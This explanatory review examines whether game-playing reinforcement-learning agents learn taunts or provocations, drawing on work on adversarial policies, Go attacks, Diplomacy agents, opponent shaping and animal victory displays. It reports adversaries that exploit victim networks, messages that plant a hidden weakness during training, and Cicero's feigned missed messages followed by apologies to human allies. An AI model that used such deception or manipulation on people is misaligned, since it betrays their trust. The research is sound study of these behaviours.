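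The bot received rewards for winning and for basic measures such as its health, so when it baited an opponent it probably gave up some reward at first to gain more later. Suppose the lost health reduces its reward by 0.2 points and a successful bait adds 0.5. Baiting then increases its average reward if it works more than 40% of the time.

According to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the bot learned from scratch by self-play, without imitation, so it did not copy this trick from people. Two days earlier, however, the professional player Pajkatt had used a similar trick against it. He baited the bot into a fight and then healed himself, partly with a magic wand, an item the bot had never faced so early in a match. OpenAI then added his choice of items to those available in training. That may have encouraged baiting, but there is no direct evidence of a connection.

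The provocation did not last long. It had probably appeared within the previous two days, because the team used Monday's version of the bot as a temporary replacement for the first wave. By the time OpenAI published its account on 16 August, further self-play had taught the bot to counter the bait. Self-play tends to have this effect because the bot plays both sides, so each successful bait also gives it an example of an attack that went badly. As attacks become rarer, the bait works less often, and in the example above it is no longer worthwhile once its success rate falls below 40%.

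A provocation can keep working for longer against opponents that do not learn from it or have never met it. It is unknown whether people would have taken this bait, because the team finished replacing the first-wave behaviour twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived to play the bot, which beat him 10–0.

The account is only a few sentences long and includes no win rates, so the baiting remains the developers' interpretation of what they watched. The behaviour was also not strictly a taunt. Losing health made the bot easier to kill, so an opponent that attacked it was responding to a real opportunity, and the bot provoked the attack by appearing weak rather than by expressing superiority, as a taunt does.

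The professional player Sumail noticed that the bot had also learned to cast spells from outside the enemy's vision. Under a rule that the developers had not known about, spells cast in view of an enemy add a charge to that enemy's magic wand. Casting out of sight denied the enemy that charge, a benefit that did not depend on surprise, though a spectator might have called the bot sneaky.

### Winning by lying down

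Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, published at a conference in 2020, tested whether an agent could win by what it showed its opponent. They used the simulated games and trained agents that Bansal and colleagues had released:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line behind a humanoid blocker.
- In Kick and Defend, a humanoid takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper.
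- In Sumo, two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" try to knock each other down or out of a ring.

The agents in these games observe their own bodies and the positions of their opponent's joints. An agent can therefore change what its opponent observes just by moving an arm.

Gleave and colleagues froze the policy of one agent, the victim, and trained a new agent, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary could play any number of games against the victim but could not inspect its network. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. No part of the reward was specifically for posture or for confusing the victim. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

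In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while the normal blocker, which had learned to stand in the way, won 47%. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up but reliably beat most of the kickers. MIT Technology Review describes victims that collapsed into a heap or wriggled around in circles.

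In Sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

#### Blinding the victim

The adversary might have won because its body was in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left everything else unchanged. The table shows how often each blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

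| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker because it could not see whom to avoid. Against the adversary, it nearly always won, whereas the sighted runner had usually lost. The adversary's posture therefore affected the runner only through what the runner observed.

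In You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone does not explain the adversary's success there. These opponents won between 30% and 50% of games in Kick and Defend, so some of the adversary's success in that game may have had little to do with its particular posture.

The adversary was much less successful in Sumo between ants than between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the ant's opponent observing only 15 joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid's opponent, which gives the adversary less to manipulate. But a four-legged body is also more stable, and the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

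The scoring rules also mattered. In the original training, a blocker that stopped the runner received 1,000 points if it was standing at the end and nothing otherwise. This gave opponents a strong reason to stay upright, so the runner would rarely have seen a skilled one lying on the ground. Gleave and colleagues instead counted every failure to cross the line as a win for the blocker. In Sumo, they also counted a fall without contact as a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted it as a draw.

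#### How close this is to a taunt

This experiment comes closest to a working taunt. The adversary's posture does not physically affect the victim, but it makes the victim play so badly that it loses. The blinding test shows that the posture works because the victim sees it. Training reinforced the posture because of the victim's reaction, as in the bobbing example.

However, the posture exploits a flaw in a particular neural network and doesn't express superiority or anything else. The kneeling sumo wrestler, for example, toppled one victim far more reliably than two others trained on the same game. A human taunt relies instead on a convention that both players know and on feelings that the victim can't easily switch off. It is also something a player adds to the game, while lying down was the adversary's whole way of playing.

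### Training the weakness away

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only against the adversary lost the ability to beat the normal blocker. A runner retrained against both did better, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% before the retraining.

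The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these adversaries won at least as often as the first ones had. They won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The runners had apparently become harder to confuse, so the new adversaries had to use physical contact. *Defending against adversarial policies* describes further rounds of attack and defence in the same game, which produced adversaries that lay on their backs or did the splits. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that retraining agents against the study's adversaries made the agents more resistant.

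Much stronger agents have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. One adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. Another got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Neither adversary was good at Go, since both lost to human amateurs.

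Stones change the position on a Go board, so this was not empty gesturing. Go is useful here because researchers have tried hard to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but after some further training that adversary won 92% of games.
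- The researchers put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which it beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the program, then won 81% of games.
- They also built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. It too lost to ring attacks.

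Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People saw only slight differences between them and found each about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each variation separately. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that always meets an opponent with the same strengths and habits has little reason to explore unfamiliar situations.

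The *Dota 2* bait didn't last long. Self-play can quickly remove a provocation that the agents themselves keep using, but it doesn't make them immune to new ones, so an agent may still be easy to provoke long after each particular trick has stopped working.

The same difficulty arises in games with more than two players. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on teams in *StarCraft II*. A defence could work when its designers knew the attackers in advance, but it failed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

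### An offer of alliance in *Diplomacy*

An agent can also lower an opponent's guard with a friendly gesture, as the *Diplomacy* agent Diplodocus seemed to do before it attacked the expert player Markus Zijlstra. In *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they secretly write orders for their units, then reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit's move or defence to make it stronger, even if that unit belongs to another player. A "support hold", which strengthens a unit's defence, has no tactical effect if nobody is threatening that unit, but the other player can still see it.

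Zijlstra also told Dharna and colleagues that, at the start of the game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of the home centres of his Austria, which players often regard as an act of war. It then won him back by building fleets, which he took as another friendly sign, and by repeatedly ordering support holds for his units.

Zijlstra interprets the orders as a signal that worked. Training could have favoured them for the same reason as the bobbing, because if players who receive support defend their borders less, useless support orders raise the supporter's expected score. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes comments from three *Diplomacy* experts who reviewed games by Diplodocus without knowing which agent had played them. One wrote that a version called Diplodocus-Low signalled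 alliances "in very human ways".

But the support orders may have had a cause unrelated to signalling. Diplodocus chose its orders by a search that balanced the expected score against similarity to human play. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the search proceeds, the probability of an action a was proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here Q(a) is the expected score of action a, τ(a) is the probability that a policy cloned from human games assigns to it, and λ sets how strongly the agent sticks to human habits. After the first turn, Diplodocus used λ = 0.0001. At this value, raising an action's expected score by 0.001 makes it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to the alternatives. Human habits then affect the choice only when actions have almost exactly equal expected scores.

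Suppose a unit with nothing useful to do can either hold its position or support a neighbour's unit, with the same expected score, and human players choose support 60% of the time. Diplodocus will then also choose support 60% of the time, even if the order has no effect. Another expert complained that Diplodocus-Low gave "plenty of meaningless signaling supports" and failed to give support when it would have helped.

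The attack does not require a plan to deceive either. Diplodocus searched only one turn ahead and relied on a network to estimate the value of the resulting position. An expert remarked that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. It could have supported Zijlstra while doing so did not weaken its own position, then attacked when he left an opening. The network could have given the support extra value for earning his trust only if it took recent orders into account as well as unit positions.

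DORA, a second agent in the same tournament, weakens the explanation that such behaviour is copied from human habits. It learned by self-play from random starting values, without any human games, yet one of the experts thought its support orders indicated its intentions and were "pretty good". Another found that it supported other players badly more often than well. If the first expert is right, support that looks like a signal can develop without copying, though it may still arise because support is often useful for reasons other than signalling.

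Zijlstra's story is one player's memory of one game. By his own account, the gesture changed his play. The evidence that Diplodocus made the gesture in order to change his play is much weaker, because a single betrayal isn't enough to distinguish a learned trick from two independent decisions in a row.

### Agents rewarded for harm

Some agents are hostile because their designers gave them that objective. *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* (Dowling, Fujimoto and Hodas, 2020) defines an antagonistic agent as one whose objective is the negative of its victim's. For *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues trained agents to minimise the victim's value, or expected return, over time. They concluded that someone without access to a game's rewards could still build an agent that hinders a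 well-trained player. *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that learns only from its victim's actions.

In a zero-sum game, minimising the victim's return is the same as maximising one's own, so an antagonistic agent has the same aim as an ordinary competitor. In other games, their aims can differ. In the earlier Gathering example with plentiful apples, an agent that shoots loses 2.5 apples for no gain, but the removed rival loses 12.5. An antagonistic agent would therefore shoot, while an ordinary one would not. Its objective directly rewards this aggression, so the behaviour is no more emergent than an ordinary agent's apple-picking.

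In cooperative games, this objective produces sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, point out that an adversary can ruin a shared task by refusing to do its part, which teaches its partner nothing. Their method requires every agent to play in a way that would be best with at least one possible partner. With this restriction, adversarial training can find real weaknesses and make agents more robust.

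Researchers can also use an antagonistic objective to test how much harm an empty signal can do. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) let an adversary attach messages to the observations of an agent that was learning a task, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The messages could not alter the task or the reward, or hide anything from the learner. They proved that the messages have no influence on a learner that stores its policy as a table, with a separate entry for each combination of situation and message, provided its starting policy treats all messages alike.

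The adversary exploited the fact that neural networks use the same parameters in many situations. Its messages made learning from the start of an attempt interfere with learning from the end, and the victims performed far worse than those that received random or blank messages. In a further experiment, the adversary used messages during training to create a hidden weakness, which later let it steer a robot arm to a target it chose.

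These adversaries had a large advantage that a competitor in an ordinary game lacks. In the pole-balancing task, the adversary trained against more than eight million victims, each of which learned from scratch, and it improved its messages by comparing how the victims' entire training runs turned out. Lu and colleagues also tested an adversary that learned alongside a single victim, as agents do in self-play. The victim eventually learned to ignore the adversary's messages.

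## Opponent modelling and when a taunt would pay

A taunt may unsettle some opponents but not others. An agent that could predict which opponents will react could taunt only those, so the value of taunting depends partly on how well the agent models its opponents.

### Predicting an opponent and changing one

Opponent modelling means predicting what another player will do. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) also count predicting that player's goals and beliefs as opponent modelling.

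An explicit model is a separate part of the program, often one that imitates the opponent. A common way to build one is to choose the parameters θ̂ that make the opponent's recorded actions as probable as possible:

θ̂ = argmax_θ Σₜ log π_θ(uₜ | sₜ)

Here uₜ is what the opponent did in situation sₜ. If a goalkeeper dived left in 70 of 100 identical situations, the best-fitting model assigns a 70% probability to diving left.

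An implicit opponent model is not a separate part of the agent. After a goalkeeper has dived left a few times, an agent with memory may start shooting to the right. Dharna and colleagues argue that learning to play poker requires this kind of modelling. Their example is Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017. It sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200, and its opponents could spend minutes wondering whether it was bluffing. Unlike a taunt, which opponents can ignore, a huge bet forces them to fold or risk a lot of money, even though it looks like bravado.

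An agent can influence its opponent as well as predict it. A kicker that expects the goalkeeper to dive left can shoot right. It can also feint left to draw the dive, which changes the goalkeeper's action but not its policy. If the goalkeeper learns from each kick, the kicker can change the policy too, for example by shooting right ten times so that the goalkeeper learns to dive right, and then shooting left. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

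### What a taunt has to earn

The value of a taunt is its effect on the opponent's later errors minus its cost in time:

value = (q₁ − q₀) · L − c

Here q₀ is the chance that the opponent makes a serious error if the agent doesn't taunt, and q₁ is the chance if it does. L is how much such an error raises the agent's probability of winning, and c is how much stopping to taunt lowers that probability.

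Suppose a taunt lowers the agent's win probability by 2 percentage points, and an error by the opponent raises it by 50. If the taunt makes an error 5 percentage points more likely, it adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, for a net gain of half a point. It breaks even if it makes an error 4 points more likely.

Such a small gain would be hard to detect in training. The block in the earlier example raised the win rate by 3 points, and the agent needed roughly 2,200 games of each kind to detect that. To detect a gain of half a point, it would need about 80,000 of each kind.

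A taunt is least risky when the agent is almost sure to win, but it also gains least then. If the agent has a 99% chance of winning, even the opponent's worst blunder can add only 1 percentage point. In an even fight, a blunder may add 50 points, but a few seconds of crouching to taunt could be fatal. A taunt is most likely to help when the opponent can't strike back for the moment and the outcome is still uncertain. Shooting games in which killed players return offer such a moment after every kill.

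Opponent modelling helps when opponents react differently to taunts. Suppose one opponent in four becomes 12 percentage points more likely to make the error after a taunt, and the others do not react. A taunt gains 6 − 2 = 4 points against an opponent who reacts and loses 2 against one who does not. An agent that taunts everyone loses an average of half a point per opponent, so training would discourage taunting. An agent that taunts only those who react gains an average of 1 point per opponent.

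The agent may have to taunt an opponent to find out whether it reacts. If one taunt shows this, the agent loses half a point on average by testing, and gains 1 point from each later opportunity against the same opponent. To gain overall, it therefore needs at least two opportunities to taunt the same opponent, and must remember what happened the first time.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning, and thereby its later behaviour. Researchers often study it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both score −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it scores 0 and the other scores −3. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but over many rounds a player can use tit-for-tat, cooperating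 first and then copying the other player's last move.

#### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a shaping method known as LOLA. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats its opponent as fixed and changes its own parameters θ₁ in the direction that raises its expected return, V₁. A LOLA agent instead assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step of its own:

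Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂

Here V₂ is the opponent's expected return, η is the size of its step, and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to its parameters, θ₂. The LOLA agent then tries to maximise the return it will get after that step, which is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁. This leads to the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The term δ∇₁V₁ is the naive learner's update, with step size δ. In the last term, which is the shaping term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent gains if the opponent's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the opponent learns.

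In an invented example with one parameter per player, θ₁ is how reliably the agent answers cooperation with cooperation, and θ₂ is how often the opponent cooperates. Raising θ₁ lowers the agent's immediate return, so ∇₁V₁ = −0.1. The agent gains when the opponent cooperates more, so ∇₂V₁ = 2. Raising θ₁ also makes cooperating more attractive to the opponent, so ∇₁∇₂V₂ = 0.3. With both step sizes set to 1, a naive learner changes θ₁ by −0.1 and becomes less cooperative, while a LOLA agent changes it by −0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.5 and becomes more cooperative.

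Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times. Pairs of naive learners mostly defected and averaged −1.98 per round. LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation.

These agents had direct access to each other's parameters, which a competitor normally lacks. The researchers therefore also tried LOLA with a model of the opponent fitted to its recent actions. They used the Coin Game, in which a player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin matches that other player's colour. LOLA agents with access to the parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. With the fitted model, this fell to about 60%, still better than naive learners, which took coins regardless of colour.

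A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. The word refers to a mathematical assumption, but a later tournament showed that the results can resemble intimidation.

#### M-FOS

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) ran that tournament in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* to test their method, M-FOS. One of its games was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one driver swerves, the one that goes straight takes 1 point from the other driver, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. LOLA agents quickly began to go straight with high probability. This earned them an average of 0.94 points against naive learners, but they averaged −85.96 against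 each other.

M-FOS treats a whole series of games as one larger game. Each step of the larger game is a complete ordinary game, or episode. Before each episode, a "meta-policy" looks at the policies both players used last time and chooses the agent's next policy. Its reward is the agent's return from that episode, and training maximises the total over the series:

J = R₁(episode 1) + R₁(episode 2) + … + R₁(episode T)

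The opponent keeps learning between episodes, so the meta-policy can sacrifice reward in one episode to make the opponent easier to exploit in later ones. M-FOS does not need a model of how the opponent learns. It can train the meta-policy by trial and error, using ordinary algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization.

The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, from series of 100 episodes.

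| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between plain defection and a policy close to extortion, in which the victim still does best by cooperating but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. The learner kept adjusting too late and scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The result against LOLA is less robust. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two different algorithms and reported the better result. The other version scored −1.03 against LOLA's −1.02, so it did not exploit LOLA.

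Neither study produced taunting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, every action affects the score, so the agents could not make a gesture that left it unchanged. The Coin Game does allow movements that don't affect the score, but neither paper reports agents using them as signals. The agents shaped their opponents by giving and withholding reward. Crouching does neither, so it could shape an opponent only if the opponent already reacted to it or had learned that something else tends to follow it.

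### Why a free message is worthless between perfect players

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, it doesn't commit the sender to anything and it cannot be checked. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) takes this definition from the economists Farrell and Rabin. The definition also fits a taunt that takes no time and exposes the taunter to no danger. Like the bobbing in the earlier example, such a message cannot raise a player's return at equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game.

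The proof starts from the fact that each of these games has a value, v. The first player has a strategy that guarantees an average return of at least v, and the second player has one that keeps the first player's average return to at most v. The proof then adds free messages from the first player.

1. The second player can ignore every message and use the same strategy as before.
2. The messages do not change the available moves or the rewards. Whatever the first player says, its moves still amount to some strategy in the original game, so its return is still at most v.
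3. The first player can also carry on as before, whatever messages it sends, and so still guarantee at least v.
4. The value of the game with messages is therefore v. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player exactly the value, so no equilibrium gives it more.

If taunting takes time and lowers the chance of winning, an agent at equilibrium would never taunt, because an opponent could ignore the taunt and gain from the delay. This argument does not rule out a taunt that takes no time and has no effect on the chance of winning. Such a taunt may persist as a habit.

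Messages that carry no reward or penalty often fail to help agents outside zero-sum games too. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate and let them exchange messages that had no meaning at first. Agents rewarded only for their own results could not use the messages effectively, but agents also rewarded for their partner's results learned to use them.

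A rival may also learn nothing from a boast. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, a game-theoretic study, proves for its model that free messages carry no information if every kind of sender wants the same response. Strong and weak fighters would both like their rival to back off, so both would make a free gesture that meant "I am strong".

The same study finds that messages can become partly informative when one kind of sender loses even slightly more by sending them than another. Suppose a strong fighter loses 1 point by standing in the open and a weak one loses 6, and either gains 4 points if a rival backs off. Only the strong fighter then has a net gain from standing there, so the gesture becomes believable. The rival must also gain from backing off, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game because anything that helps the strong fighter hurts the rival.

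### What escapes the proof

The proof leaves several ways for a taunt to pay:

- **Imperfect opponents.** The proof requires an opponent that is able to ignore the message. The runners that fell over at the sight of a blocker lying on the ground were not.
- **Opponents that are still learning.** In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both average zero, but M-FOS won 0.20 points per round from a naive learner by repeatedly leading it into policies that it could exploit. It did this through its choices of heads or tails, without any messages.
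- **More than two players.** A gesture can persuade a rival to attack somebody else. Both the sender and the rival may gain, at the third player's expense.
- **Repeated meetings.** These do not help on their own, because a series of zero-sum games between the same two players is itself a zero-sum game. They do give an agent time to discover an opponent's weaknesses or shape its learning. If fights harm both sides, a reputation for strength can also spare both of them a fight.

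*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models opponents who are not fully rational, starting from the example of the Allies' feint at Calais before the 1944 Normandy landings. In some versions of the model, fully rational players exploit less rational ones with lies that carry no penalty, but are not fooled themselves.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an attacker wins if it lands where the defender is not waiting, and that it announces "Calais" before landing in Normandy. If 20% of defenders believe the announcement and the rest choose between the two places at random, the attacker wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the lie. If another 20% expect a lie and wait in Normandy, the advantage disappears, so the lie helps only when believers outnumber sceptics.

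### Why self-play gives taunts little to work on

Ordinary self-play between two agents closes most of these gaps because there are no third players and the opponent is a copy that trains on the same games. Training therefore corrects the reaction that made the taunt worthwhile, as with the *Dota 2* bait. Some of the reaction may remain, because agents that no longer taunt give each other little practice at ignoring taunts.

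Most self-play also computes the return separately for each game, so a taunt earns no credit for making the opponent nervous in the next one. Even if the taunt changes what the opponent learns, the policy gradient cannot reward the taunter for it. LOLA and M-FOS were designed to account for an agent's effect on its opponent's learning. In the Coin Game, for instance, Lu and colleagues reset the memory of the M-FOS agent's playing network after each episode, and only the meta-policy carried information forward.

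The known cases mostly fit this argument. The bait did emerge in self-play, so self-play does not rule out provocation, but the bait gave the opponent a real chance of a kill. The adversaries that won by lying down trained against frozen victims that could not learn to ignore them. Diplodocus made its friendly gestures in a seven-player game, where an order in one turn can affect alliances for the rest of the game.

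Cicero, Meta AI's agent for the version of *Diplomacy* in which players may talk, is another example from a game with several players. According to Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop it, Cicero sometimes stopped answering an ally while it made a move the ally would dislike. It then often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. The apology didn't use up a move, and it worked on imperfect opponents whose cooperation Cicero still needed. Cicero probably learned this behaviour from human messages, so the example does not show that such talk arises from self-play.

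If an agent still made empty taunts that lowered its reward after long self-play in a two-player game, that would be evidence against the argument. No such case is known, but many of the games researchers use offer no obvious way to taunt.

### Victory displays in animals

Biologists have studied a close relative of the taunt, the victory display, in animals that meet again. *The occurrence and function of victory displays within communication networks* (Bower, 2005) defines it as a display that the winner of a contest performs but the loser does not. For example, *Crab Gloats After Winning To Discourage Rematches* (Wilcox, 2017) describes how a winning male mangrove crab, *Perisesarma eumolpe*, plants one claw in the ground and rubs it vigorously with the other, making both a sound and a visible movement.

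*Victory displays* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2006) used game theory to examine two explanations for why winners display after a fight. In "browbeating", the display discourages the loser from starting another fight with the winner. In "advertising", it tells others who won, in case they did not watch the fight or could not identify the winner. Both explanations were logically sound. Browbeating produced the most intense displays when dominance brought a large reproductive advantage, and advertising did so when the advantage was small. When dominance brings little advantage, a winner gains little from subduing one particular loser.

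#### When browbeating works

Browbeating has to benefit both animals. The winner gains if

(p₀ − p₁) · C > k

Here p₀ is the chance that the loser attacks again without the display, p₁ is the chance that it attacks again after the display, C is how much the winner would lose by fighting again, and k is how much it loses by displaying. The formula is the same as the one for the value of a taunt, but with rematches in place of errors. If the display cuts the chance of a rematch from 30% to 10%, and the winner would lose 5 units in a rematch, the display is worth making if the winner loses less than 1 unit by making it.

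The loser should stay away if its chance of winning a rematch, multiplied by the value of the prize, is less than the penalty for fighting. With a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 10 and a penalty of 3, a rematch is worth 2 − 3 = −1. With a 40% chance, it is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the loser should attack despite the display.

The loser already knows that it lost, so it must learn something else from the display, perhaps that the winner has energy to spare. In *After the fight* (2025), Radford, Morris-Drake and Arbon reviewed research on the sounds animals make after contests. They suggest that signalling is easier for winners than for losers, because winners are probably in better condition. Such a difference can make a boast believable.

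#### The evidence from crabs and crickets

Chen, Carrasco and Ng (2017), in *Mangrove crab uses victory display to “browbeat” losers*, staged 27 trials between randomly paired male crabs and analysed the 77 fights that followed. They measured whether and how soon losers started another fight. At any given moment, a loser that had not yet done so was less likely to start one if the winner had displayed. Radford and colleagues summarise the result as losers being three times less likely to start another fight after a display.

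The crabs themselves determined which losers saw a display. Other research in the review found that winners were more likely to display after more intense fights, which may also leave losers more exhausted. The analysis included other factors besides the display, but an experiment that controls the display gives stronger evidence.

Losing field crickets (*Teleogryllus oceanicus*) usually fought less after the winner sang. When researchers surgically muted the winners, this reduction disappeared.

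There is also evidence for advertising. Males of another field cricket, *Gryllus veletis*, displayed more in front of other males than when they were alone or watched only by females. Among little blue penguins, recordings of contest winners raised rival males' stress levels more than recordings of losers did, and males were less likely to threaten the winners.

These results have limits. Radford and colleagues note that sounds after a fight could simply come from excitement. In one of the *Gryllus veletis* studies, the arena was so small that losers could not move away as they would in the wild. The mathematical models cover only three individuals at a time.

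#### What an agent would need

Radford and colleagues point out that a signal after one contest can also be a signal before the next. Many game-playing agents have no next contest, as far as their training is concerned. For victory displays to emerge from reward alone, several conditions would have to hold:

- The agent meets the same opponent or a witness again, and its return includes those later meetings.
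- The other player can perceive the display and connect it with the winner when they next meet.
- Another fight would cost both sides something, so the loser gains by avoiding it.
- The display costs a strong agent less than it would cost a weak one that was bluffing.
- The fights it prevents would cost the winner more than the display does.

OpenAI's sumo game does not meet most of these conditions. The return covers a single bout, and the game is zero-sum, so the loser cannot gain by leaving the winner alone.

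Gathering, the apple-collecting game, comes closer. It is not zero-sum, two players can meet many times in one game, and both lose time by fighting. A researcher could give the agents a memory of earlier fights and add a display action that briefly exposes the player, which should be riskier for a poor shot. If displays then became common only when players met repeatedly, this would be good evidence for browbeating.

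### Whether taunts change how people play

People can be imperfect opponents of the kind that the zero-sum proof excludes. If taunts make them play worse, an agent that plays against people could benefit from taunting. Experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task and that taunts can make people play better.

#### Trash talk between people

*Trash-talking* (Yip, Schweitzer and Nurmohamed, 2018) reports six studies of how people respond to trash talk. In the first two, people who received trash talk from a competitor performed better than people with the same financial incentives who received none. They were also more likely to see the competitor as a rival, which helped to explain their greater effort. In the third, the targets were especially motivated to punish their opponents and see them lose.

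The remaining studies had more mixed results. Trash talk increased effort in competitive tasks, but rudeness reduced it in cooperative ones. Targets were also more likely to cheat than people who received neutral messages, and performed worse on a creative task.

These results make q₁ − q₀ negative for a task that depends mainly on effort. If a taunt lowers the opponent's chance of an error by 1 percentage point and nothing else changes, the taunter loses half a point through the opponent's better play and 2 points through the delay. A taunt might still help the taunter when the opponent has to improvise, as the creative task suggests. A fast video game requires both effort and improvisation, so the net effect is hard to predict.

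#### Trash talk by a robot

*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University, tested trash talk by Pepper, a humanoid robot. Forty people each played 35 rounds of a game against it. In each round, the player saw eight gates, each with a reward, a penalty and a probability that a guard stood behind it, and chose one to attack. Players learned the results only after the last round.

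The robot made encouraging comments to half the participants, such as calling the person a great player, and discouraging comments to the other half, such as "I have to say you are a terrible player". The comments did not depend on how well people were playing, and the robot's game strategy was the same in both groups.

Roth and colleagues measured how rationally people chose by fitting a parameter λ to their decisions. In this model, the probability of choosing a gate is proportional to

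exp(λ × expected score of the gate)

A player with λ = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high λ almost always picks the best gate. The estimated λ was 0.51 with discouraging comments and 0.58 with encouraging ones. If two gates differed by 2 points in expected score, a player would choose the better one about 73% of the time at λ = 0.51 and 76% at λ = 0.58.

The researchers concluded that discouragement made people less rational, but the evidence is weak. They reported no significance test for the difference in rationality. Discouraged participants beat the robot in 16 of 20 cases and encouraged participants in 15 of 20, which was not a significant difference. Some participants played a second session in which the robot switched its tone. In their first session, these participants showed the opposite pattern, with estimates of 0.39 for discouraging comments and 0.23 for encouraging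 ones.

The experiment also had no silent robot for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the groups came from insults doing harm and how much from praise helping. Talking may have been distracting whatever its tone. Twelve participants thought the robot was trying to distract them, and four of those had heard only encouragement. The clearest effects were on feelings. People who heard the discouraging comments liked the activity less and were less happy afterwards.

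The researchers wrote the robot's lines with a language program, so the robot did not learn to taunt. An agent that had to learn to taunt from its results against people would need far more games than such experiments provide. If taunting gave a benefit of half a percentage point, 40 people would each have to play about 4,000 games before the difference reached twice its standard error. Self-play could supply the games, but copies of the agent may not react to insults as people do.

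## Display behaviour copied from human players

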